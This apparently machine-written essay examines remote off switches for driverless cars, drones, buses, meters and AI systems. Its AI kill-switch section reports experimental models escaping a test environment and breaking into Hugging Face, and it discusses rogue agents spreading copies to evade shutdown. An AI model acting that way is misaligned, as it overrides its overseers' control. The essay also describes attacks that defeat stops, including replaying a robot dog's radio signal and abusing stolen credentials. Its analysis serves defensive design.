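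Sending orders through the company means that hundreds of police and fire departments do not need keys to every make of car, so fewer people can lose or misuse those keys. The company can also see which cars carry passengers and which streets are open. But the public then depends on the company to be available, competent and willing to act. California backs its orders by threatening to revoke the company's permit, which works on a business that wants to keep operating in the state.

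That permit is a form of central control. The DMV can immediately restrict a fleet's size, hours, area or type of road if it finds an imminent hazard. It can also suspend vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving system. For customer-owned cars, manufacturers have to explain that use of the self-driving feature depends on the manufacturer's permit. One DMV decision can therefore affect private cars as well as taxis, though the manufacturer still has to carry it out.

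State law contains both kinds of control. Testing permits lapse after two years unless the company renews them, but a deployment permit stays valid until the company gives it up or the department suspends or revokes it. The department therefore has to act to end a commercial service. Some of the new duties may not survive a legal challenge. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, notes that federal vehicle rules may override design requirements such as the voice device. It discusses the two-minute duty separately, as a rule of the road, so that duty seems less likely to be overridden.

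### The freeway pause of November 2026

On 11 November 2026 the DMV restricted Waymo's permit, barring its driverless cars from California's freeways after three of them entered a construction closure on 5 November and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). A spokesperson told Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, that the pause took effect the same day.

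This is the best recent example of an operator withdrawing one behaviour from a whole fleet. No car had to stop for good, and Waymo went on giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo withdrew the cars' permission to drive on freeways but not their ability to do so, and it continued to test them there with specialists at the wheel. The withdrawal also applied outside California, whereas the DMV's authority ends at the state line, as Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

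Waymo took longer to decide on the change than to make it. The recall documents that Rivers describes list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In November, Waymo imposed the nationwide pause only on the day the regulator intervened. It had acted faster in the spring, after seven of its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes on 18 May. Its safety committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving, according to the filing quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. The company had the same connection to its cars on both occasions.

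Waymo had also tried to correct the problem before. It made changes meant to keep its cars out of construction zones and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but the cars kept entering the zones. At the end of November the closed-lane recall still had no final remedy, and the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Central command worked better for withdrawing a behaviour than for repairing it, since an operator can keep cars off freeways without knowing exactly why they misread a closed lane.

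The pause is good evidence that a cooperative operator can change what its own fleet does, but weak evidence about how a remote stop would work in an emergency or under attack. Waymo told reporters which day the pause happened, but not the time by which every car had left the freeway. The company also owned all the cars, and nobody was trying to block the order.

Frequent updates also make the evidence go out of date quickly. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from its safety record. Likewise, if the software that carries out a stop order changes every few weeks, a successful trial in March is weak evidence that the order will work in September unless the operator repeats the trial.

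### What central command depends on

The operator has to protect its signing keys, because a thief with the right key could send orders that every car accepts as genuine. Operators reduce this risk by keeping keys in special hardware and requiring several employees to approve an important order. California requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands", but lets them choose the method.

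Central command needs a link that works and is fast enough for the situation. The state's rules require a redundant communications network, continuous monitoring of the link and a description of what the car does if the link fails. Even a working link may be too slow to prevent a collision. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, told KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that delay becomes a serious problem when remote staff help a car travelling at 70 miles per hour. At that speed, a car travels nearly 16 metres during a half-second delay. The car therefore has to handle sudden dangers itself, and central command is better suited to dangers that last minutes or longer.

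Finally, the cars must still be running the operator's software. Waymo is unusually well placed to ensure this. It owns every car that its flood recall might have affected and knows what software each one runs, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A manufacturer that sells its vehicles gives up some of this control. California tries to preserve it by forbidding manufacturers to let a customer's car drive itself on public roads until the car has installed the available updates. In effect, a car's permission to drive itself expires when it misses an update. But the car's own software has to enforce this rule while the car is in the customer's possession.

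## The case that a stop binds only machines whose holders accept it

Sceptics of remote shutdown accept that a company like Waymo can stop cars it owns, but they doubt that anyone can remotely stop a machine whose owner wants it to keep running. A customer's car spends most nights in a private garage, where the manufacturer cannot see what happens to its software.

1. A remote stop is a message.
2. Software on the machine decides what the message does.
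3. Whoever holds the machine can replace that software.
4. Anyone can copy the replacement to other machines of the same kind.
5. A remote stop therefore covers only the machines whose holders leave it in place.

A holder is anyone who has the machine along with some time and tools, such as its owner, a thief or an army that has captured it. Holders who want to remove a stop do not need the skill to do it themselves if they can copy someone else's work. An expert might need months to rewrite a robot's software, but other holders then only have to install the result. Software that spreads between machines by itself would not need willing holders.

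### Which premise each defence denies

A hard-wired stop makes premise 2 false. If a radio receiver feeds a safety relay directly, replacing the software does not disable the stop. A holder can still open the machine and bypass the relay, but must do so on every unit. This makes copying a workaround much less useful, which may be the main advantage of hardware against hostile owners.

One objection to premise 3 is that if a machine runs only signed software, its holder cannot sign a replacement because they don't have the manufacturer's key. Sceptics answer that the holder does have the part that checks signatures, and that someone may find a flaw in it or take out the whole computer and keep the motors, battery and frame.

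Premise 2 still applies to permissions that expire, because software usually has to read the permission and act when it runs out. This is true even if such permissions seem to avoid premise 1 by stopping the machine when messages cease.

The word "can" in premise 3 covers anything from changing a setting to months of laboratory work. How many holders will do it depends on the effort required and what they gain. Consumer drones offer the longest record, because millions of private owners have had drones with limits built into their software.

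### DJI's flight limits

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, introduced no-fly zones in 2013. *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) explains that the drone finds its position by satellite and compares it with a map of restricted areas. If the drone is about to enter one, it stops. Like a remote stop, this boundary, called a geofence, depends on software running on a machine that a stranger holds.

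In November, DJI (2015) announced a version of its geofencing system with three kinds of zone. In a warning zone, such as a wildlife reserve, the user only received a message. Around airports, the drone stayed grounded until the user unlocked the zone through an account verified with a payment card or phone number. DJI left users responsible for having permission to fly there, but investigators could later trace who had unlocked a zone. In the most sensitive places, such as Washington, D.C., users could not unlock the zone.

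Even then, DJI opposed a law requiring geofences and said strict ones were the wrong approach in most cases. It designed its own system mainly to keep newcomers from flying into restricted areas by mistake.

On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with "enhanced warning zones". The app now alerts the user but does not stop the drone. DJI (2025) said the change put control "back in the hands of the drone operators", in line with the regulators' principle that the operator bears final responsibility. In a second post that week, DJI added that regulators had never required geofencing and had preferred measures such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast the equivalent of a number plate.

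There were practical reasons too. Pilots with instant official approval to fly near an airport still had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to review the request, as did rescue services. DJI handled more than a million override requests in 2023, according to Straight Arrow News' *Drones linked to most near midair collisions at 30 US airports*. In Europe, where DJI had begun similar changes in 2024, its maps sometimes blocked takeoffs in places outside any official zone, as benchmark.pl's *Drony DJI z nową funkcją w Europie. Współpraca z EASA* reports.

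The 2025 change reached a drone only when its user connected the app to the internet and pressed "Update". Users who ignored the notice kept the old limits. A manufacturer tightening its limits this way would also depend on users to update, and they would have less reason to do so. Altered firmware that removes such limits has circulated among drone owners.

DJI's history supports the sceptics' conclusion, but for a somewhat different reason than the one they give. DJI's own decision to stop blocking flights removed more protection than owners' tampering did. A limit that the law does not require lasts only as long as both the maker and the holder want it.

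### Whether the limits made a difference

Losing the geofence would hardly matter if most owners had ignored or removed it. Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University tracked drones around Florida airports in 2018 and compared the flights with DJI's zones. According to AVweb, they found that zones did little to deter pilots unless they restricted flight, and that warnings and easily overridden limits had no significant effect. This suggests that a software limit can restrain ordinary users, and that replacing it with a warning gives up most of the benefit. However, the sample was small, and AOPA's *Study finds drones flying into danger* notes that the researchers could not tell whether pilots who flew close to runways knew of the danger.

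Brendan Schulman, who led the development of the 2015 system as DJI's policy chief and later left the company, criticised the removal of automatic geofencing. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes him as writing that there was "substantial evidence" that it had contributed significantly to aviation safety. DJI says the earlier change in Europe had produced no evidence of increased risk.

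American data do not settle what effect the end of DJI's geofencing had. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), found drones flying above the 400-foot ceiling and close to airfields. It raised concerns about the end of geofencing, but its data cover November 2023 to November 2024, when the US geofence was still in force. According to Magill's *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (2026), the FAA received 617 reports of drones near airports from April to June 2025 and 601 in the same months of 2026. Both periods came after the geofence ended, and investigators often find no evidence that a reported drone was there.

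### Machines whose builders choose the stop

Owners of DJI drones had to accept or defeat a limit that somebody else had designed, whereas people who build drones around an open-source autopilot start without one. ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used autopilots, are free programs that anyone may download, change and install. According to their official documentation, both let the user choose what the aircraft does when it loses its link to the operator, such as returning to its starting point or landing. The user can also turn off the response to losing the ground station.

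These settings have good uses. A survey drone over open fields may be safest if it finishes its route, while one flying indoors should not climb and try to fly home. But the settings also mean that premise 3 needs very little proof. The holder doesn't have to defeat any protection or even replace the software, because its developers intended the holder to decide.

In Ukraine, companies sell autonomy as a separate part. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from a Washington think tank, describes modules usually smaller than a bar of soap. Each has a chip with its own software, and some also have a camera. The modules can recognise a target or steer the final approach without a human pilot. Buyers fit them to small quadcopters, long-range strike drones and gun turrets on ground vehicles.

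A drone's manufacturer may have designed a remote disable, but whoever installs a module like this decides whether that command still reaches the motors. Buyers also have a strong reason to rely less on radio, because jamming cuts the link. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%, partly because the drone no longer needs constant contact. Some weapons can still attack after contact ends.

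The same study complicates premise 4, because copying is not always easy for an outsider. Ukrainian developers encrypt the software in their modules because an opponent can copy captured hardware within weeks but takes much longer to reproduce encrypted software. The encryption protects the developer but does not guarantee a stop, since an army that buys thousands of modules from a willing supplier does not need to break it.

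Ukraine's use of autonomy was still limited when CSIS described it. In 2024 the armed forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, while the country built about two million drones of all kinds. Human operators still decided which targets to engage and could override the autonomous functions, because the army wanted that control and the installers provided it.

### The 2026 debate on off switches for AI

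Lawmakers faced the same problem in 2026 with AI systems that have no body. In July, OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same week, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability.

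An emergency order under the US AI Kill Switch Act would go to the company, as in California's rules for driverless cars. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the government would get no switch of its own. The bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and only companies that run them for outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from them. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The Indian Express reported that the bill had stalled by September.

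California's executive order of 18 September did not require a switch either. It gave officials and experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The panel has since proposed letting the state order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

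These proposals work through companies that control their own models. A California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 applied to models that firms "directly control", according to L.A. Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible 'kill switch'* (2026). Neither that bill nor the federal one covers somebody who runs a downloaded copy at home. In effect, the drafters accepted the sceptics' conclusion and wrote rules for the holders they could reach.

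Experts disagree mainly about how much a stop leaves out if it binds only machines whose holders accept it. Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organisation, told USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that stopping a system in one building could be "trivially easy". In the same article, the law professor Thinh Nguyen said that an AI agent consists of a model and a small program that directs it, so if one company cuts off its model, the program can switch to another company's. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, said in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that an operator can deny an agent the computing power it needs, but if the agent had spread copies of itself, someone would have to stop them all at once, device by device.

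Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and legally cut the electricity to a rogue AI system. Officials might not know where the system was running, and backup power had kept data centres going in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use the federal bill to solve such emergencies immediately.

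One proposal is meant to make premise 2 false for AI, as hardware does for robots. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, suggested chips that run only with a valid licence, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Without a licence, such a chip would stop, whatever model it was running. But existing versions would need hardening against tampering, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to use the licensed ones.

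A robot is easier to stop than a copied AI model in one respect. Its holder can copy the software but not the body, which can be in only one place at a time and eventually needs charging. Police can seize a robot that does not respond to a remote shutdown command, if they can find it and approach it safely.

### Accidents and determined holders

Defenders of remote stops reply that most holders never alter their machines. The million override requests that DJI received in 2023 support this claim, since many pilots who wanted to exceed a limit asked the manufacturer to lift it. A stop that fails against a few determined people may still prevent many accidents among everyone else.

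Suppose a company has sold 10,000 delivery robots and 200 owners have removed the remote stop. If all the robots are equally likely to have an accident, the stop is available in 98% of accidents. Owners who remove it may also take more risks, but even if their robots have five times as many accidents each, the stop is still available in about 91%. Now suppose five owners plan to use their robots to hurt someone. All five have a reason to remove the stop first, so it may not be available in any of those cases.

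| Who causes the danger | Share of cases in which the stop is available |
|---|---|
| Any owner, by accident, at equal rates | 98% |
| Any owner, by accident, with altered robots five times as accident-prone | about 91% |
| Five owners who plan an attack and remove the stop first | 0% |

Even if 98% of a manufacturer's robots accept a remote disable, we can infer almost nothing from that about protection against an attack, because determined holders can remove the stop. The sceptics are therefore right about those holders, but a removable stop still has some use.

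Even among careless holders, the benefit depends on how the limits are implemented. In January 2025, days before DJI lifted its US limits, one of its small drones damaged the wing of a plane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. The drone's pilot later admitted losing sight of it, Straight Arrow News reports. Geofencing should help to prevent this kind of mistake, yet the geofence was still in force. In DJI's 2015 design, the app needed an internet connection to receive temporary limits, such as those around fires.

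Manufacturers can use relays and signed software to make a stop harder to remove, but they also influence how many people want to remove it. A rescue team that waits hours for permission to fly has a legitimate reason to look for a way around the limit, and the altered software it finds may remove other protections too.

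## The case that a remote off switch adds a danger of its own

Another reason for owners to want a remote stop removed is that somebody else might use it. Some security researchers and public transport operators worry about this more than about a runaway machine. A runaway robot endangers the people near it, but an intruder who can send a fleet's stop command can halt every unit at once and choose when to do it. Making the stop more reliable also makes it more useful to the intruder.

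### Electricity meters with an off switch

Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, computer scientists at Cambridge University, made this argument about household electricity in *Who controls the off switch?* (2010). Utilities in Europe and the United States were about to install hundreds of millions of smart meters that could cut off a home's supply on a remote command. The utilities wanted this feature mainly so they could move customers who fell behind on their bills to prepayment without sending anyone to the house. Britain planned to route all meter messages through a single central system.

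Before smart meters, anyone who wanted to black out a country had to attack power stations, substations or transmission lines, which utilities were defending better every year. Smart meters would let an attacker switch off homes directly. In the worst case that Anderson and Fuloria describe, the attacker takes over the central system and orders every meter to cut the supply, then to replace its cryptographic keys with ones only the attacker knows, so the utility can't switch the meters back on. Electricians would have to bypass the meters house by house, and replacing them would take years.

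The paper lists hostile states, terrorists, environmental activists, blackmailers and disgruntled former employees among the possible attackers. A blackmailer would need to switch off only a few meters to make the larger threat believable. RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, similarly suggests that a state might be able to coerce another merely by threatening to disable its transport.

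Removing the off command would not remove the danger, because a software update can also disable a meter. Anderson and Fuloria point out that technicians can restore 100 broken routers in a few hours, but that the same fault in eight million meters would be a catastrophe. Similarly, many vehicles have no command labelled "stop", but their manufacturers can change the software they depend on.

### Unwanted stops on record

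The known cases are far smaller than a national blackout. In February 2010, drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or their horns sounded for no apparent reason. They had bought the cars from Texas Auto Center, a dealer that used starter interrupts to make customers pay on time. Police arrested a 20-year-old former employee and said he had used a former colleague's password to disable more than 100 cars, as Carlton (2010) reported in *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*.

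The dealer had closed the man's own account when it laid him off. Schneier's *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* quotes a Wired report that he first searched for particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 whose cars had the device and began working through it alphabetically. The Christian Science Monitor's *Disgruntled hacker remotely disables 100 cars* reports that the dealer's manager at first dismissed the complaints as mechanical failure. The trouble ended only when the dealer reset its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010).

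Owners missed work and paid for tow trucks, but the devices could not stop a car in traffic. The intruder reached only about a tenth of the cars. With a button that disabled every car at once, he could have stranded all 1,100 customers before anyone suspected an intrusion.

A single credential can also give access to machines well beyond those of one dealer's customers. In 2025 Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said hackers had obtained a management key for an outside cloud service and used it to change data and programs on customers' Go1 robot dogs (Axios, *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025). Unitree shut the service down and said its newer models were unaffected.

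An attacker could stop one of Unitree's robot dogs without stealing a key, because each dog had a radio receiver that cut its power in response to a particular signal without checking who sent it. Vice's *Hacker Finds Kill Switch for Submachine Gun–Wielding Robot Dog* reported that in 2022 a security researcher made a dog collapse by copying the signal from its remote control and sending it again. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-2675* (2022), an entry in a public register of security flaws, confirms that an attacker within radio range can power down a Go1 without authentication. OpenCVE's copy of the entry lists no fix or workaround from the manufacturer.

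Anyone may press the red button on a factory robot too, but they have to stand next to it, where other people can see them, while a radio stop can be sent from out of sight. The address and error-detection codes in wireless emergency stops protect against noise and mix-ups, but they don't prevent this kind of misuse, because an exact copy of a genuine message contains the right codes. Designers also need a cryptographic check that is fast and reliable enough not to delay a genuine stop.

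In 2011, a headset cord aboard the frigate USS Halyburton started the self-destruct countdown of a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter. The cord hit the space bar on the operator's keyboard, which a software fault had caused to act like the Enter key and activate whatever was selected on the screen. UAS Vision quotes this account from a report of 24 June 2011 by the Pentagon's director of operational testing. A cryptographic check would not have helped, because it would have accepted an order from the genuine control station.

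According to Fox News, the helicopter survived because the self-destruct took several steps to complete. The Pentagon report, which HarpGamer reproduces, describes another fault, in which an operator could lose the link to the aircraft by deleting a target from a list during flight. Breaking Defense reported that the Navy's programme manager rejected much of the review. But a Navy spokeswoman said the team agreed with many of the criticisms and had made changes, according to a local newspaper article that UAS Vision reprinted.

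### Two buses in a mine

In the best-documented recent case, nobody is known to have used the switch. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, tested whether outsiders could spy on its electric buses or interfere with them. It drove two buses into a disused mine west of Oslo, where the rock blocked outside signals. One was a new bus from Yutong, the world's largest bus manufacturer, and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Specialists from the telecoms company Telenor and the University of South-Eastern Norway supported the test, according to Bus-News.

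Technicians had to connect physically to the VDL bus to change its software, ScandAsia reports, because it could not receive over-the-air updates. The Yutong bus received updates over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card, which also gave the manufacturer access to the system controlling the battery and power supply. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* concludes that Yutong could therefore "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

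The qualification "in theory" is important because Ruter found a route to equipment the bus needs to run, but did not report that anyone had used that route to stop a bus. No one could drive the buses remotely either, according to Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). Ruter's chief executive told the newspaper Aftenposten that the results were less bad than he had feared.

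The specialists also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other clients use. The platform's provider has since fixed them. A flaw there is arguably more worrying than Yutong's own access, because Yutong would ruin its export business if it disabled its customers' buses, while an outside attacker would not have that deterrent.

EVMagz reported that about 850 Yutong buses were operating in Norway. The Associated Press puts Ruter's own fleet at more than 100, while *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’*, a critical article in the German trade magazine Nahverkehrspraxis, cites Aftenposten's figure of about 300.

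Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said the unit handling the data connection had no physical link to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said it installs updates only after the customer confirms them, and that removing the SIM card does not affect normal driving.

Much of this denial is compatible with Ruter's finding, since a manufacturer may be unable to steer or brake a bus but still able to disable its power supply. Customer consent is a better answer, but only if the bus itself enforces it. If the manufacturer's servers handle consent, an intruder who controls them may be able to skip that step. The remaining disagreement is over whether the data connection can affect propulsion at all. An independent team could settle this by trying to stop a bus through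 that connection in a closed yard.

The comparison between the two buses was also uneven. The Norwegian bus industry objected on transport.no (2025) that a new European bus would have had many of the same components as the Chinese one. Jeppe Gaard of Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, said that any electric bus with online software can in principle be deactivated remotely, according to *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down remotely* (Thubron). *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a later Danish review found no documented security gap specific to Chinese buses. Movia still plans to tighten its security in response to the Norwegian test, according to *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026).

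Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) has since taken a similar view in a consultation paper, *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), which treats the manufacturer's access as a weakness of modern buses in general. The ministry considers a Chinese cyberattack on China's own vehicle brands unlikely. It is more concerned that an attack on one supplier could disable a considerable share of the country's buses when it needs them to evacuate civilians or move troops. According to magyarbusz.info's *Norway moves to curb the rise of Chinese buses* (2026), about 19% of Norway's 12,603 buses come from countries with which it has no security cooperation, chiefly China, and the share could reach about 60% by 2033.

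### What cutting the link costs

The Yutong bus had only one outside connection to its critical systems, so Ruter could isolate the bus fairly easily. Ruter also began introducing a delay on incoming signals so that its engineers could examine updates before they reached the bus. It is developing firewalls to keep control local and will set stricter security requirements when it buys buses. Ruter wants these measures in place soon because it expects the next generation of buses to be more integrated and therefore harder to secure.

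If an operator cuts the link, the manufacturer can no longer stop the bus remotely, but it also can't repair it quickly. Helsinki's transport director, Johanna Wallin, told MTV Uutiset that some operators had already disconnected their Yutong buses (*Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"*). Those operators can no longer use remote diagnostics, and she said warranty repairs might suffer too.

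Suppose a technician needs an hour to update each bus by cable. Updating 850 buses would take one technician about 21 working weeks, or ten technicians about two weeks, whereas an over-the-air update could reach most of them overnight. The delay is manageable for routine improvements, but if the update fixes a dangerous fault in the brakes or batteries, operators might have to keep buses in the depot until a technician reaches them.

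Some countries already accept this drawback. England has about 600 Yutong buses, and workshops install their software updates on site, according to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). A British investigation concluded in January 2026 that someone could technically disable the buses remotely, but found no evidence of sabotage. Singapore's authorities also require a wired connection and authorised staff, RSIS reports.

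Delaying updates keeps more of the benefit, since they still arrive over the network. It also lets the operator test an update on one bus first, which would catch most crude attacks and many honest mistakes. Malicious code that waits for a certain date could pass this test, and engineers without the manufacturer's source code would struggle to find it. Isolation has a similar gap, because it blocks new commands but does not remove software already on the bus.

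Norway does not yet know how well its buses would work offline for long periods. In Samferdselsdepartementet's *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18* (2026), the ministry asked the national road authority to study the question and report by 1 February 2027.

Ruter can give up remote control more easily than Waymo could. Every Yutong bus in Oslo has a driver who can brake, so a manufacturer's remote stop adds little to passengers' safety. A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, and cutting its link would remove the operator's main way of dealing with a dangerous fault. The objection to remote off switches is therefore strongest for machines with a person at the controls.

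### Limiting what one command can do

Defenders of central command accept that an off switch is a target, but argue that designers can make it hard to exploit, for instance by requiring several people to approve an order. Anderson and Fuloria borrowed this idea from nuclear weapons, where designers have to prevent one person from firing alone without letting the loss of one person disable the arsenal. A shutdown system likewise has to prevent one person from stopping the machines alone, but still work if one person is lost.

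Suppose five people hold approval keys. Each has a 1% chance of losing the key to an attacker in a given year, and a 90% chance of being reachable in time when the operator needs a genuine stop. If all these events are independent, the chances are as follows.

| Approvals required | Attacker obtains enough keys in a year | Enough people are reachable for a genuine stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 99.999% |
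| 2 of 5 | 0.1% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 99.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 59% |

Requiring a second approval cuts the risk of theft by a factor of 50 and barely affects a genuine stop, but requiring all five would make the stop useless in an emergency. These figures hold only if the approvals are independent, and one flaw in the computer that collects them could compromise all five at once. Approval also takes time, so this method suits fleet-wide orders better than an order to stop one car that is about to hit somebody.

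Limiting how many machines one sender can disable per hour would give the operator time to notice an attack. With a limit of 50 an hour, an intruder discovered after two hours would have stopped 100 vehicles. But if a genuine defect required the operator to immobilise all 4,488 of Waymo's recalled cars, doing so would take almost four days. The operator could limit only the most drastic commands and leave milder ones, such as an order to stay off freeways, unrestricted.

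The limit must also be kept where the intruder cannot change it. A car cannot detect how many others have received the same order, so orders must be counted where they are signed. Anderson and Fuloria suggested putting a regulator's key inside equipment that would normally authorise only a few thousand meter transfers a day. In their example, the transfers would rescue customers whose supplier's key had been stolen. At 4,000 a day, transferring a company's four million customers would take 1,000 days, so the regulator would need a way to lift the limit, which an attacker could also try to steal.

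A local override lets somebody at the machine reverse a remote shutdown. Some prepayment meters have a button that releases an extra 20 kilowatt-hours after the credit runs out, and some starter interrupts allow a temporary restart. With such an override, many of the Austin drivers would not have needed a tow truck. An override works well against a distant attacker, but a hostile person in possession of the machine can use it to ignore a legitimate order. Anderson and Fuloria rejected a universal "on" switch for a similar reason, since customers could use it to avoid paying. Limiting how long the override lasts is a reasonable compromise for a bus, since a day may be enough to complete an evacuation. A local override doesn't help an empty driverless car, because nobody is on board to use it.

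Commands that only prevent the next start are the simplest protection against crashes, and the Austin case suggests that they work. They offer much less protection against disruption. An attacker who blocked every bus in a city from starting at four in the morning would cause no collisions but would leave the city without buses. Like starter interrupts, these commands also cannot stop a driverless car that is already moving.

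A compulsory waiting period is better when the purpose is not urgent. Anderson and Fuloria proposed that a meter notify the customer and wait about fourteen days before switching to prepayment, so that an attack would become obvious before it took effect. Lenders could do the same with cars. Using one instant command for both emergencies and unpaid bills exposes every customer to sudden disconnection, even though unpaid bills are not urgent.

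Buyers can also spread their fleets across several suppliers, as Norway's ministry recommends. Suppose each supplier has a 1% chance a year of an attack that disables all its buses. A city with one supplier has a 1% chance of losing its whole fleet. With four equal and independent suppliers, it has about a 4% chance of losing at least a quarter of its buses, but only one chance in 100 million of losing them all. The average loss is the same, but a city that has to evacuate people will much prefer having four suppliers. The advantage shrinks if the suppliers share an update platform.

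If machines need regularly renewed permission to run, an attacker can also stop them all without stealing a key, by blocking renewals until their permissions expire.

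## What happens when the stop command does not arrive

Links between machines and their operators also fail without any attacker, so every designer has to decide what a machine should do when it loses contact. This is the first point on which the four groups disagree. Machine-safety engineers want the machine to stop, as it does with a safety-rated wireless stop. Fleet operators worry about needless stops, and critics of the remote off switch worry that anyone with a jammer could stop the machine. Sceptics expect that people whose machines keep stopping will remove the rule.

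Uncrewed aircraft put these positions to a hard test, because they lose contact fairly often and most responses require them to keep flying.

### A kill switch that needs an order

In 2019 the US Army Research Laboratory built a kill switch for tests in which one person supervises up to eight drones. *Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes how each drone carries a small unit with its own radio, processor and battery. The unit controls a relay that can cut power to the flight controller, the computer that keeps the drone stable and on course. The operator can disable one drone or all of them, even if a flight controller has failed.

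The relay opens only when an order arrives. If the unit loses power or contact, the drone flies on, because the laboratory did not want a fault in the kill switch to bring down a healthy drone. The ground station sends a heartbeat almost seven times a second, but if 15 attempts in a row go unanswered, which takes just over two seconds, the system only turns off a light on the operator's panel. The operator then knows that the kill switch can't reach that drone. This is a weakness in a system built to deal with drones that fly away from the test area.

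In its field tests, with one unit up to 664 metres from the ground station, the heartbeat dropped out several times, for up to a few seconds, until the testers adjusted an antenna. If the system had been designed to cut power when the heartbeat stopped, some of those gaps could have caused a crash.

In bench tests, all eight units obeyed a simultaneous order within a fraction of a second, but some confirmations arrived late because the radio could not handle so many replies at once. This problem would grow with the size of the group, and an operator with a hundred drones might have to wait some time to learn which ones had obeyed.

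### Five responses to silence

On small drones, a heartbeat message usually goes out once a second, and the receiver treats the link as lost after four or five are missed, according to MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, the documentation of a widely used drone message format. The aircraft then starts its lost-link procedure. Some open-source autopilots let users choose the response. The options in *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for one of these autopilots, PX4, fall into five groups.

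| Response | What it depends on | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hover or circle | Working flight control and enough energy | The aircraft stays up until its battery or fuel runs low |
| Return to base | Flight control, navigation and a clear route | It may hit an obstacle or fly the wrong way |
| Land on the spot | Flight control and clear ground below | It may come down on a road or in water |
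| End the flight | A device that stops the motors or makes the aircraft unable to fly | It falls, sometimes under a parachute |
| Continue the mission | Flight control and navigation | Nobody can call it back |

Flight termination is the only response that can work without the control software, and only if the designer has built a separate device for it. The other four rely on the software to fly the aircraft, so they work well when the radio fails but poorly when the autopilot fails. On PX4, even flight termination is carried out by the autopilot, and it is off by default because it is dangerous.

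### How long to wait

If a drone flying at 15 metres per second waits 3 seconds to react after losing contact, it travels 45 metres on its last instructions. A shorter timeout reduces that distance but causes more needless stops when the connection drops briefly. If each drone in a fleet of 1,000 averages 0.01 interruptions an hour that outlast the timeout, the fleet averages 10 needless stops an hour.

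To see how quickly the numbers change, suppose that each drone's link drops once an hour and that the share of drops lasting longer than T seconds is 0.01^(T/3). This formula matches the example above at 3 seconds.

| Timeout | Distance flown before reacting | Needless stops per hour among 1,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
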